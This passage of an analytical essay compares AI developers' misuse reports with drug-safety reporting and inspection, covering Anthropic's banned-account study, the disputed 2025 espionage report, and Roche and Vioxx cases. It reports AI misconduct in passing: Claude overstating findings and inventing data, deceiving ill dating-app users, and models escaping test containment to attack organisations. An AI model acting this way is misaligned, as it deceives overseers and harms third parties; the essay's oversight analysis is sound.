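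These admissions help establish that particular weaknesses exist. Except for the Iranian developer's ten requests, they don't show how often the safeguards fail, and even that figure comes from one persistent user.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, then matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

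Anthropic also devised a risk score from 0 to 100 for each account. The score adds points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors. Suppose a user scores 0 out of 10 for intent, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for possible impact. Multiplication gives zero, while addition gives 17 out of 30. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to notice inexperienced users who accidentally build dangerous programs. The score is a sensible way to decide which accounts investigators should look at first, but it doesn't measure the probability or expected harm of an attack.

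The most striking result is that the share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. This could have happened in several ways without attackers becoming more dangerous.

One is selection. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, and the researchers chose them because they had enough detail to identify the techniques. If investigators began to document serious cases more thoroughly and minor ones less so, the sample would become riskier even if the banned users did not. The following figures are invented:

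| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| All banned accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accounts of medium or higher risk | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, accounts with enough detail | 100 | 140 |
| Low-risk accounts with enough detail | 200 | 110 |
| Medium or higher risk, as a share of the study | 33% | 56% |

The share of risky users among all banned accounts is 20% in both halves, but the study would show the same rise that Anthropic found.

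Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could have a similar effect, but they point out that more users were asking for help inside networks they had already broken into. This is some evidence of a real change, though better detection could also have uncovered more of those users.

The changes in behaviour were also fairly modest. Searching for user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while the median user used 16 techniques in both halves. If many accounts were just below the boundary of a higher category, a small increase in their scores can move them above it, so the 22.6-point rise in the share above that boundary may exaggerate how much users changed.

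The study's findings about which techniques identify dangerous users are partly circular. The 54 users who moved from one computer to another inside a network (lateral movement) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. But Anthropic's scoring gives lateral movement some of the highest weights, so these users were bound to score well above average. The researchers checked for a different kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score. The ranking of the accounts barely changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the original), which suggests that it doesn't depend much on how skilled Anthropic thought each user was.

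Several conclusions hold despite these objections. Banned users sought Claude's help with all 14 of the broad stages in the ATT&CK catalogue. They used it much more for preparation than for work inside a victim's network. 69% used it to develop tools or other capabilities, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. The number of techniques a user used correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27).

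The study cannot show whether hackers in general became more dangerous, or whether more of them were using AI, because it gives no total of banned accounts for either half and includes only people Anthropic caught.

Comparing the study with the September 2026 report shows how much the selection of cases matters. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the report's hacking operations, but such use was uncommon among the study's 832 accounts. Some of the difference may be real, because most of the September cases are more recent. Even so, a reader who saw only the selected cases would have a very different idea of ordinary misuse.

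### Routine statistics

Developers also publish some totals. Anthropic's transparency pages give half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals and reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI publishes figures on child safety and has occasionally given a running total for its misuse reports. It disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to Parameter.

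An account is a poor unit for counting misuse. In Anthropic's September report, the person fabricating news in Bangladesh used 29 accounts, while a single account used for research on the smallpox family of viruses served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. If Anthropic bans the 5,380 accounts connected with Moonshot, it adds 5,380 to its total for stopping one campaign. Counting networks is no better unless the company defines the term, because a network could be two people or two hundred.

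The number of successful appeals is useful, but it can be far lower than the number of wrongful bans. Suppose a developer wrongly bans 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and it reinstates 80. Its figures show only 80 mistakes, because most of the others opened a new account or went to a competitor instead of appealing. Appeals also don't help measure how many criminals the developer failed to notice, since those people have no ban to appeal.

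Counts of child safety reports are more informative because the law gives all the reports the same purpose and the same destination. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2025, about 79 times the 947 it sent in the first half of 2024. The increase does not show how the rate of abuse on its platform changed, because over the same period OpenAI also gained users, let them upload images in more of its products and expanded its capacity to review reports.

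Ratios can be even harder to interpret. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim, based on internal signals, that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. To assess this ratio, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI identified each kind of use, particularly since competent scammers try to hide their purpose. Even an accurate ratio would be weak evidence about the balance of harm, because one scammer can send a message to thousands of people, while a recipient usually asks about a single message.

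### What drug data contain

For drug safety, by contrast, the FDA publishes a record for each case in its database, with the drug, the outcome and any dates, and codes every reaction using a standard medical dictionary. Anyone can download these records and count the cases of liver failure for a particular drug. The public files leave out the written account of what happened, so they are much less vivid than a misuse report, but researchers don't have to rely on the manufacturer to choose the interesting cases.

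Many drug event reports are incomplete. *Completeness of serious adverse drug event reports received by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2014* (Moore et al., 2016) checked whether reports included basic facts such as the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. Fewer than half of manufacturers' reports of serious events did, compared with more than four-fifths of those that patients and health professionals sent directly to the FDA.

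A legal duty to report therefore doesn't guarantee a useful report. Without the date, a researcher can't tell whether the patient fell ill two days or two years after starting the drug, or even whether the illness came first. One likely reason for the gap is that manufacturers must report even cases they hear about by chance, such as when a patient mentions an illness while ordering more medicine. A doctor who reports directly to the FDA has usually decided that the case is worth describing properly.

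Moore and colleagues could measure how much information was missing from drug safety reports because the reports were public and used the same fields. Nobody can do the same for AI misuse reports, because they have no standard fields.

### A calculation that chosen cases do not allow

Even incomplete drug reports can reveal a suspicious pattern. A common method compares how often a reaction appears among the reports for one drug with how often it appears among the reports for all other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

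PRR = (a / n) / (c / m)

Here a is the number of reports that mention the reaction for the drug in question, and n is the total number of reports for that drug. For all other drugs, c is the number of reports that mention the reaction and m is the total.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports for one drug (2%) mention liver failure, compared with 200 of the 100,000 reports for all other drugs (0.2%). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 2% divided by 0.2%, which is 10. This example easily meets all three criteria in a rule of thumb that British researchers proposed in 2001 for deciding which patterns deserve a closer look: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which suggests that the difference is not just chance.

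The method doesn't require the number of patients who took each drug. Even heavy under-reporting doesn't distort the ratio if the missing reports are spread evenly. If the database had received half as many reports of every kind, the figures would be 10 of 500 and 100 of 50,000, and the ratio would still be 10.

The PRR compares reports, not patients, so a PRR of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. If a news story about headaches prompted another 1,000 people to report headaches from the drug, liver failure would fall to 20 of 2,000 reports and the PRR to 5, even though the drug's effect on the liver hadn't changed. Publicity about liver failure could raise the PRR.

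A developer could apply the method to its own files. Suppose it has investigated 1,000 cases of misuse on its newest model, 20 of them about weapons, and 100,000 cases on older models, 200 of them about weapons. The PRR is again 10, which would be a good reason to examine the new model's safeguards. But suppose the developer publishes only the five most interesting weapons cases and the five most interesting other cases from each group. Weapons cases then make up half of the published cases in both groups, so an outsider calculates a PRR of 1 and sees no problem.

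Publishing more stories of this kind wouldn't reveal the overall pattern of misuse, because the developer chooses which cases to publish. Drug reports are also an incomplete sample, but they come from thousands of doctors, patients and companies, and no single manufacturer decides which reports about its competitors' drugs appear alongside reports about its own.

### Reasons to publish a case, and reasons not to

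A misuse report can make a company look vigilant even when its model's refusal doesn't stop the operation. Bloomberg Government headlined a 2026 story *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*. One of the operations was a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help with it, but according to the OpenAI report on which the story was based, the user's own status updates suggested that Chinese law enforcement then ran the campaign without ChatGPT.

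OpenAI also connects its reports with its political positions. IT Brew (2025) noted that the October 2025 report cited OpenAI's submission to the White House on AI policy as evidence of the company's commitment to "democratic AI". OpenAI promoted its February 2026 report in the *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* issue of its policy newsletter.

The June report on Chinese campaigns is the clearest example. OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and PC Gamer wrote in the headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI argued that the campaigns mattered because they revealed China's intentions towards American AI. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the company chose the cases more for their political significance than for the harm they did.

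The report also denies a claim, which it calls "entirely false", by accounts on X that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the posts, but included them because the accounts had interacted with others in one of the Chinese campaigns. OpenAI is well placed to know whether its data were stolen, but it would also suffer most if people believed they had been, so its denial needs evidence beyond its own statement.

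In its September report, Anthropic accuses competitors, naming seven Chinese AI companies. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, including sensitive material from Chinese companies and a Russian defence agency. If this is true, those customers had a right to know. But Anthropic is the main source for these claims and a commercial rival of the companies it accuses, and this section of its report gives outsiders no indicators of compromise they could use to check its account.

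Some passages also support Anthropic's own products and policies. The report says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of the model's safeguards, and turned to weaker targets. It also argues that companies will have to retain some data to provide advanced biological abilities safely. Anthropic had dropped such a requirement shortly before, because customers objected.

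None of this makes the findings false. Publishing a report can also hurt a company, which is one reason to take parts of it seriously. Anthropic gained no obvious advantage by disclosing that Claude helped to draw up a list of citizens for the Chinese security services, or that it kept deceiving dating app users who had told it they were ill. People seldom invent damaging stories about their own products, so these admissions deserve more trust than the claims about Zhipu's frustration. But Anthropic also chose which failures to admit, so the admissions don't show that it has disclosed the worst ones.

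Published reports can also help other developers when they give specifics rather than flattering generalities. OpenAI credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" with helping it recognise the work of an actor it had already banned.

### The dispute over the November 2025 espionage report

Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign drew the sharpest public argument of any misuse report. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. The report named no victims and contained no indicators of compromise.

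Security researchers objected quickly. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained about the missing indicators and pointed out that the attackers had relied on existing tools. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was frightening people so that open models would be regulated out of existence.

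Anthropic added to the doubts with an error in its announcement, which first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far slower.

The critics were right that security companies normally publish indicators, and that readers had little to check without them. There were also understandable reasons to withhold them, since victims may still have been repairing their systems, and attackers who use common tools leave fewer distinctive traces. Anthropic's report also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, which doesn't suit an advertisement.

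Indicators would have settled only part of the argument. A company that found one of the attackers' addresses in its own records could have confirmed that somebody had attacked it, and perhaps linked the attack to China, but the address would not have shown whether Claude or a person had typed the commands.

An outsider would need the conversation logs and a definition of "work" to test the figure of 80–90%. Suppose a person chooses the target, approves the break-in and decides what to steal, while Claude issues 997 commands. Claude took 99.7% of the 1,000 steps, but an ordinary network-scanning program could account for a similar share. If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign was new because Claude also decided what to try next, which a percentage of steps doesn't measure.

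Anthropic supplied more detail in June 2026, when Guru and colleagues reported that the group had run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on an operating system designed for security testing and connected it to open-source hacking tools. They counted 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, fewer than several low-risk users had used, but gave the group the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it had linked those techniques together. This explained more clearly why Anthropic considered the campaign important, but still gave defenders nothing to search for in their own systems.

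The September 2026 report came much closer to what the critics had wanted. For several hacking groups, Anthropic published internet addresses, domain names or the names of malicious programs, and it connected one group to an attack method that Microsoft had independently described in July. Anthropic added no such evidence about the 2025 campaign but reported that the campaign's way of working had since spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

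These later cases make it much more believable that a group could have used Claude as Anthropic described. They can't confirm how many organisations this group broke into or how much of the work Claude did, so the public still has to rely on Anthropic's reading of its own logs for both.

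## Inspections and penalties

Drug regulators have legal powers to inspect a manufacturer's records and procedures, so they don't have to rely on what the company chooses to send. Inspectors can compare a patient's original complaint with the report the company filed, or discover that it filed none. AI developers face no comparable routine inspections, although the European Commission and California both gained some powers over them in 2026.

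### How an inspection works

Under the FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Drug Experience (PADE) Inspections Compliance Program* (2022), its instructions to inspectors, a specialist team chooses companies each year according to risk, and local offices cannot start such inspections themselves. Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, also selects by risk. Its *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* mentions factors including new active substances, the size and complexity of the company and its contractors, and the company's record in earlier inspections. Other inspections have a specific trigger. Of the 32 inspections the MHRA carried out in 2021–22, nine followed intelligence it had received, and five checked whether companies had fixed critical problems.

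The FDA normally tells a company that inspectors are coming. EU law also permits unannounced visits, and British inspectors may enter business premises at any reasonable time, by force if they have a warrant.

Inspectors ask how news of harm could reach the company. The FDA's list of possible sources includes complaints, lawsuits, medical journals, the company's social media pages, business partners and patient support programmes. For each source, inspectors check whether somebody monitors it and passes possible adverse events to the safety staff. They also identify the contractors involved, because a manufacturer remains responsible for any reporting work it gives to another company.

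Inspectors also trace individual cases. Suppose a patient tells a contractor's helpline on 3 March that a new drug put her in hospital with liver failure, which is not on the label. The contractor forwards the message on 20 March, and the manufacturer reports the case to the FDA on 30 March, giving 20 March as the date of receipt. The report appears to have taken ten days. But the 15-day reporting period starts when the contractor has the basic facts, so an inspector who checks the helpline's own record will see that it took 27 days. The inspector can also check how staff judged the event's seriousness, whether they tried to get missing details, and whether the FDA's computer system confirmed receipt of the report.

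The FDA tells its inspectors to trace filed reports back to their sources to check whether the reports are accurate. It also tells them to start with sources, such as call logs or contractors' files, and look for matching reports, because checking filed reports can't reveal cases the company never reported. If a company has omitted or misrepresented something relevant, the inspector must copy the source documents and the report.

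After an inspection, FDA inspectors list any problems on a form, and the company can respond. The agency then classifies the whole inspection as needing no action, voluntary action by the company, or official action by the FDA. British and EU inspectors instead grade each finding as critical, major or minor. A critical finding is a problem that harms patients, could endanger public health or seriously breaks the law. The company can comment on the draft report, and it proposes corrections, which inspectors may return to check.

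### What ordinary inspections find

The British figures below come from *MHRA Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report Published*, the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report 2016 2017* and its report for 2019–20. The European Medicines Agency, which coordinates drug regulation across the EU, published the EU figures in its *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025). For the EU, the table covers only the ten inspections requested by the agency's committee on human medicines. It leaves out another 49 carried out under national programmes.

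| | Inspections | Critical findings | Major findings | Minor findings | Major findings per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2014–15 | 48 | 27 | 169 | 155 | 3.5 |
| UK, 2016–17 | 37 | 6 | 150 | 84 | 4.1 |
| UK, 2019–20 | 22 | 5 | 76 | 46 | 3.5 |
| EU, 2024 | 10 | 0 | 29 | 58 | 2.9 |

Inspectors typically find several major problems per visit, even though companies have had these duties for decades and usually know that inspectors are coming. Critical problems have become much less common. In the EU inspections, managing and reporting adverse reactions was one of the three most common problem areas and accounted for 12 of the 29 major findings. Those 12 findings involved tasks such as submitting reports, following them up, searching medical journals and collecting reports from every source in one place.

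The figures don't show what share of harm is missing from companies' reports. One major finding might involve ten missing reports or 10,000, and the MHRA often groups several breaches into a single finding. Regulators also choose companies to inspect partly because they expect problems, so the average company may do better than the average inspected one.

The MHRA has also been inspecting less, so the fall in critical findings doesn't prove that companies have improved. QbD Group's *A Deeper Dive into the MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice (GPvP) Inspection Metrics* counts 17 inspections in 2022–23, about a third of the number eight years earlier. But critical findings per inspection also fell, from 0.56 in 2014–15 to 0.23 in 2019–20, and the smaller number of inspections doesn't explain that.

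What inspectors find also depends on which sites they visit. Of the 59 EU inspections in 2024, 52 were at the site of the company's qualified person for pharmacovigilance or of the master file that describes its safety system. Only six were at a contractor, a licensing partner or an affiliated company, the kinds of sites where the largest known gap in a European company's reporting began.

### The Roche case

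In January 2012 the MHRA began a routine inspection of the British headquarters of the Swiss drug company Roche. Britain was then in the EU, and the MHRA was responsible for checking Roche's safety reporting for the whole EU. The MHRA's report in May contained three critical findings, according to the High Court's judgment in *Roche Registration Ltd v Secretary of State for Health* (2014).

The inspectors were particularly concerned about Access Solutions, an American programme run by Genentech, which belongs to Roche. The programme helped patients and doctors with insurance and payment for Genentech's drugs, many of which Roche also sold in Europe. The MHRA said that Genentech and McKesson, one of the programme's outside contractors, had received reports of adverse events and failed to pass them on.

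In June 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that the programme had collected about 80,000 reports that nobody had checked to see whether they should go to European regulators. They included 15,161 reports of deaths. The inspection had also found problems with the handling of about 23,000 other suspected reactions and about 600 from clinical trials.

The number of deaths is alarming, but Roche's drugs didn't necessarily cause all 15,161. The programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, because it managed their insurance payments and deliveries. Many of Roche's best-known drugs treat cancer, so a high number of deaths was to be expected. The agency didn't know how many were due to the disease and how many to the drugs, or whether patients' own doctors had already reported some of them.

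The total also fell from 80,000 to about 23,000, according to a Roche spokesman cited in Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. PharmaTimes' *Roche Kadcyla OK, drugs cleared as safe after EU probe* gives Roche's later figures as 23,000 unreported adverse events, 13,000 of them fatal. But in 2012 the European Medicines Agency had used a figure close to 23,000 for the other suspected reactions, so it isn't clear that the two totals are comparable.

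In mid-2013, a year after Roche was told to correct its system, Genentech discovered about 1.2 million more records from Access Solutions that might mention an adverse event. The number of actual cases was probably far smaller, but neither Roche nor the regulators had known the size of the problem when they began to correct it. The MHRA returned that autumn, also visiting Genentech in the United States, and made two more critical findings. It judged that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in making the agreed corrections.

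**What the missing reports contained.** In November 2013 the European Medicines Agency finished reviewing the newly supplied data on Roche's medicines, including 19 that the EU had authorised centrally, and found no important new safety concerns. The question was not entirely closed, because inspectors were at Genentech that same week. Roche kept sending data, and the agency reached the same conclusion in its July 2016 update, *Infringement procedure against Roche*. None of the drugs needed a change to the terms of its licence.

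In October 2012, at the European Commission's request, the agency opened the first case under a 2007 regulation that allows the Commission to fine drug companies up to 5% of their annual EU turnover. The agency sent the Commission its report in April 2014. The Commission returned the file in July 2015 for more investigation and received a second report a year later. The case ended without a fine. European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine* gives the largest possible fine in its title.

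Roche meanwhile argued in court that the MHRA had used the 2013 inspection to gather evidence for the penalty case without properly telling the company, which might otherwise have sought legal advice or refused to answer some questions. The Court of Appeal ruled that the MHRA had acted lawfully, as Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator’s Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015) reports.

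In December 2017, more than five years after the case began, the Commission closed it without a fine. It had considered the evidence and was satisfied with Roche's corrections, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. Roche accepted all the inspection findings. The MHRA had decided in July 2012 not to refer the matter to its enforcement group for a possible criminal investigation.

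### Why Roche's submissions could not reveal the gap

Outsiders could have read only what came from Roche's safety department, and the missing reports had never reached that department. An analyst checking Roche's submissions for missing dates, late reports or odd wording could not have found the gap, for the same reason that Ma and colleagues could not count the reports that companies never sent.

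Regulators would not have been suspicious of a low number of reports, because most adverse reactions go unreported. They could not have told from the submissions alone that some of Roche's missing cases were in a contractor's files.

The proportional reporting ratio would not have revealed the gap either. The ratio would be wrong if the missing reports had a different mix of reactions from the ones Roche sent, but nobody could know that without seeing the missing reports.

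To find the gap, somebody had to know that Access Solutions existed, ask what its staff did when a patient reported an illness, and compare its files with Roche's safety database. Unlike an independent scientist, a regulator could require Roche to answer.

An AI developer could have the same kind of gap. Suppose its investigators write accurate misuse reports about every case they handle, but a reseller or the customer support team receives fraud complaints and never forwards them. The published reports would look the same as those of a developer with no such complaints.

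### Whether penalties deter

If an FDA inspection finds serious problems, the agency usually starts by sending a warning letter for significant violations or an untitled letter for less serious ones. The choice depends partly on whether the violations were repeated or deliberate and on what the company has done to correct them. If the company still doesn't comply, the FDA can seek a court injunction. It can seize a drug over reporting failures only after withdrawing the drug's approval, and withdrawal would also deprive patients who need the drug. FDA inspectors should refer evidence of false or withheld reports to criminal investigators.

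In the 1980s, SmithKline and Eli Lilly were prosecuted for reporting failures, but the more recent failures at Pfizer and Actelion described earlier led to warning letters. FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* says that the agency may take enforcement action when companies don't correct problems promptly and adequately. Companies can therefore often avoid a penalty by fixing their systems after inspectors find a problem.

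European regulators have more legal options. Besides the 5% fine for reporting failures, the Commission can fine a company up to 0.5% of its EU turnover for giving misleading answers or refusing to answer certain requests during an investigation. Member states can impose their own penalties, and some reporting failures are crimes in Britain. But the first case under the 2007 regulation ended without a fine, more than ten years after the regulation was introduced.

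The medical journal Prescrire called the Commission's decision an "extremely conciliatory verdict" and objected that it had excused Roche because the missing reports did not change the balance of benefit and harm for its drugs. The objection is persuasive because Roche could not have known that the reports were harmless before anyone assessed them. A company that ignores 80,000 reports takes the same risk with patients' safety whether or not the reports later reveal a safety problem.

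A simple calculation also suggests that rare fines are a weak deterrent. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year that inspectors will discover a serious gap, and a 5% chance of a fine if they do. Even a $685 million fine would then cost the company about $3.4 million a year on average (685 × 0.10 × 0.05). If a thorough safety department costs $10 million a year more than a careless one, the threat of a fine would not justify the expense.

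However, the calculation leaves out most of what Roche suffered. The company had to evaluate the old reports, search the newly discovered records, host more inspections and defend itself for five years. The press also linked its name to the number 15,161. Outsiders can learn about less famous failures too. In 2024 the MHRA released redacted inspection reports on companies including Alnylam, Glenmark and Dr Reddy's in response to a freedom of information request, *FOI 24/115*.

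Some evidence suggests that other companies learned from the Roche case. The MHRA (2023) listed its inspectors' findings about patient support programmes, the kind at the centre of that case. Inspectors made 42 findings in the four years from April 2012, but only nine in the next seven years, with none in the last two of those. Companies may have fixed their programmes after seeing what happened to Roche, without anyone being fined. But the MHRA was also carrying out fewer inspections, and its inspectors may have focused on other areas.

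Heavier penalties could also make inspections less effective. Peter De Veene, who was responsible for Roche's safety monitoring, told the High Court that companies normally cooperate openly with inspectors and tend to accept their findings, even those with a weak legal basis. If every inspection could lead to a large fine, lawyers would advise employees to say less. Inspectors depend on employees to tell them about obscure programmes and contractors, so they might then miss gaps like Roche's. This is a good reason not to fine companies for every mistake they disclose, but a much weaker one for excusing a company that has fallen short on its promised corrections, as the MHRA judged Roche had.

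### Who can demand an AI developer's records

The European Commission has the broadest powers written specifically for AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers.

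The AI rule sets a lower maximum percentage than the drug rule (3% rather than 5%), but the fine could be larger because it is based on worldwide turnover rather than EU turnover. A company with turnover of €20 billion worldwide, including €4 billion in the EU, could be fined up to €200 million under the drug rule and €600 million under the AI rule.

The Commission first used these powers to ask about the behaviour of developers' own models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU.

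On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic as of 6 December.

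The legal basis is uncertain, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that it might, because the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will be examining how the companies test and contain their models, and would have no obvious need to read files about fraudsters, spies or violent users.

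California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. They apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A developer could be liable for failing to report a critical safety incident, breaking its own safety framework or making certain false statements about catastrophic risk. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. Several violations could add up to more, but few misuse cases are critical safety incidents.

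SB 53 does not set up an inspection programme either. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can investigate companies under other laws, and in January 2026 he announced an investigation of xAI after people used its Grok model to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Investigators in such a case may demand internal records. But the inquiry began with harm that was visible online, whereas the MHRA found Roche's unassessed reports during a routine visit, before any public complaint about them.

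Privacy regulators can also ask for records about particular people, though OpenAI has gone to court to challenge British Columbia's order over the Tumbler Ridge conversations. None of these authorities has published an examination of a developer's full misuse files, including the cases the developer investigated, those it dismissed and those it left out of its public reports.

An official making such an examination would also have less to work with than a drug inspector, because AI developers have no general duty to keep records of the misuse they find. The Commission could ask for records of serious incidents, which the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to keep. But it might not be able to obtain the file on a user whom a developer investigated and banned before anyone was hurt, and the developer might no longer have that file.

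## Harm found by people outside the company

Outsiders corrected the manufacturers' accounts of three well-known drugs, Vioxx, Avandia and Mediator, without inspecting the companies' files. They used hospital records and insurance claims, which the manufacturers did not control, and trial results that one manufacturer could no longer keep private. Outsiders have also caught AI developers leaving things out, but they have much less data.

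### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

Merck sold Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, from May 1999 to September 2004. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, more than 80 million people took it. Its main attraction was that it damaged the stomach less than older painkillers. Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, described in *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, by giving 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems but more heart attacks.

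*The New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The article reported 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and four among a similar number of patients on naproxen. It left out three more in the Vioxx group, which would have made the comparison 20 against four. The authors later explained that these three happened after the trial's cutoff date for counting heart problems. But the trial kept counting stomach problems for another month. In December 2005 the journal's editors published a formal expression of concern, pointing out that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks months before publication.

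Although only three heart attacks were omitted, they mattered because all three patients had a low risk of heart disease. The article had suggested that the extra heart attacks were concentrated among high-risk patients who should have been taking aspirin anyway. It also proposed that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, rather than Vioxx causing them. VIGOR could not settle this because none of its patients took a placebo.

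Merck had told the FDA about the three cases, and the agency put them on its website in February 2001, so outsiders could redo the calculation. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis of the FDA's data that found significantly more heart attacks, strokes and other dangerous clots among patients on Vioxx. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the FDA to request further safety trials, but the agency only required Merck to add precautions to the label.

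Like VIGOR, Merck's ADVANTAGE trial had missing cases. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that its published results left out some patients' deaths. Jeffrey Lisse, first author on the ADVANTAGE article, said that Merck had written the first draft and that he had relied on the heart data the company showed him. Lawsuits later made many of Merck's internal documents public.

Doctors' reports to the FDA were unlikely to settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who treats one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Someone had to compare large numbers of patients who took Vioxx with similar patients who did not.

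David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues did this with the records of Kaiser Permanente in California. Kaiser is both an insurer and a hospital group, so its files showed which drugs patients received and whether they later had heart attacks. The researchers identified about 1.4 million patients who had taken Vioxx or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Over 2.3 million person-years, 8,143 of these patients had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. For each case, the researchers chose four other patients of the same age and sex from the same region, then checked what each of the five was taking at the time.

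The study reported its results as odds ratios. For an event this rare, an odds ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk. Compared with patients taking celecoxib, the most common alternative, those on Vioxx had an odds ratio of 1.59. For doses above 25 mg a day it was 3.58, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 10.11 because few patients took that much. The study also tested the explanation that naproxen protects the heart. Patients on naproxen had an odds ratio of 1.14 compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers, which gave no sign of the strong protection that the VIGOR paper had proposed.

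Graham presented early results in August 2004, and the full study appeared in 2005. Outside data strengthened the case against Vioxx, but Merck withdrew the drug between those dates because of decisive evidence from another Merck trial, which compared it with a placebo.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. Graham and colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths, while *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* attributes to Graham an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. *Early Identification* gives a weaker worldwide figure of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That equals 80 million patients multiplied by the 16 extra events per 1,000 in Merck's last trial, but many people took Vioxx for a much shorter time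 than the trial's patients did.

### Avandia and a register the company had to publish

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and the statistician Kathy Wolski began studying the diabetes drug Avandia without patient records from its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). They used trial summaries that GSK had published online. In 2004 New York's attorney general had sued the company for concealing unfavourable trials of a different drug, the antidepressant Paxil, in children. To settle the case, GSK agreed to publish summaries of its trials, and these included trials of Avandia.

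In May 2007 Nissen and Wolski published an analysis that combined 42 trials, most of which had never appeared in a medical journal. They calculated that Avandia raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, although the combined totals showed a slightly lower rate among patients who took it. Heart attacks occurred in 86 of about 15,600 patients who had taken Avandia (0.55%) and in 72 of about 12,300 who had taken a placebo or another drug (0.59%).

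They were right not to compare the totals, because the trials differed in how ill their patients were and in what share of them took Avandia. An invented example with two trials shows how this can mislead:

| | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks on the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of healthier patients | 4 of 4,000 (0.10%) | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) |
| Trial of sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
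| Both trials added together | 44 of 5,000 (0.9%) | 61 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

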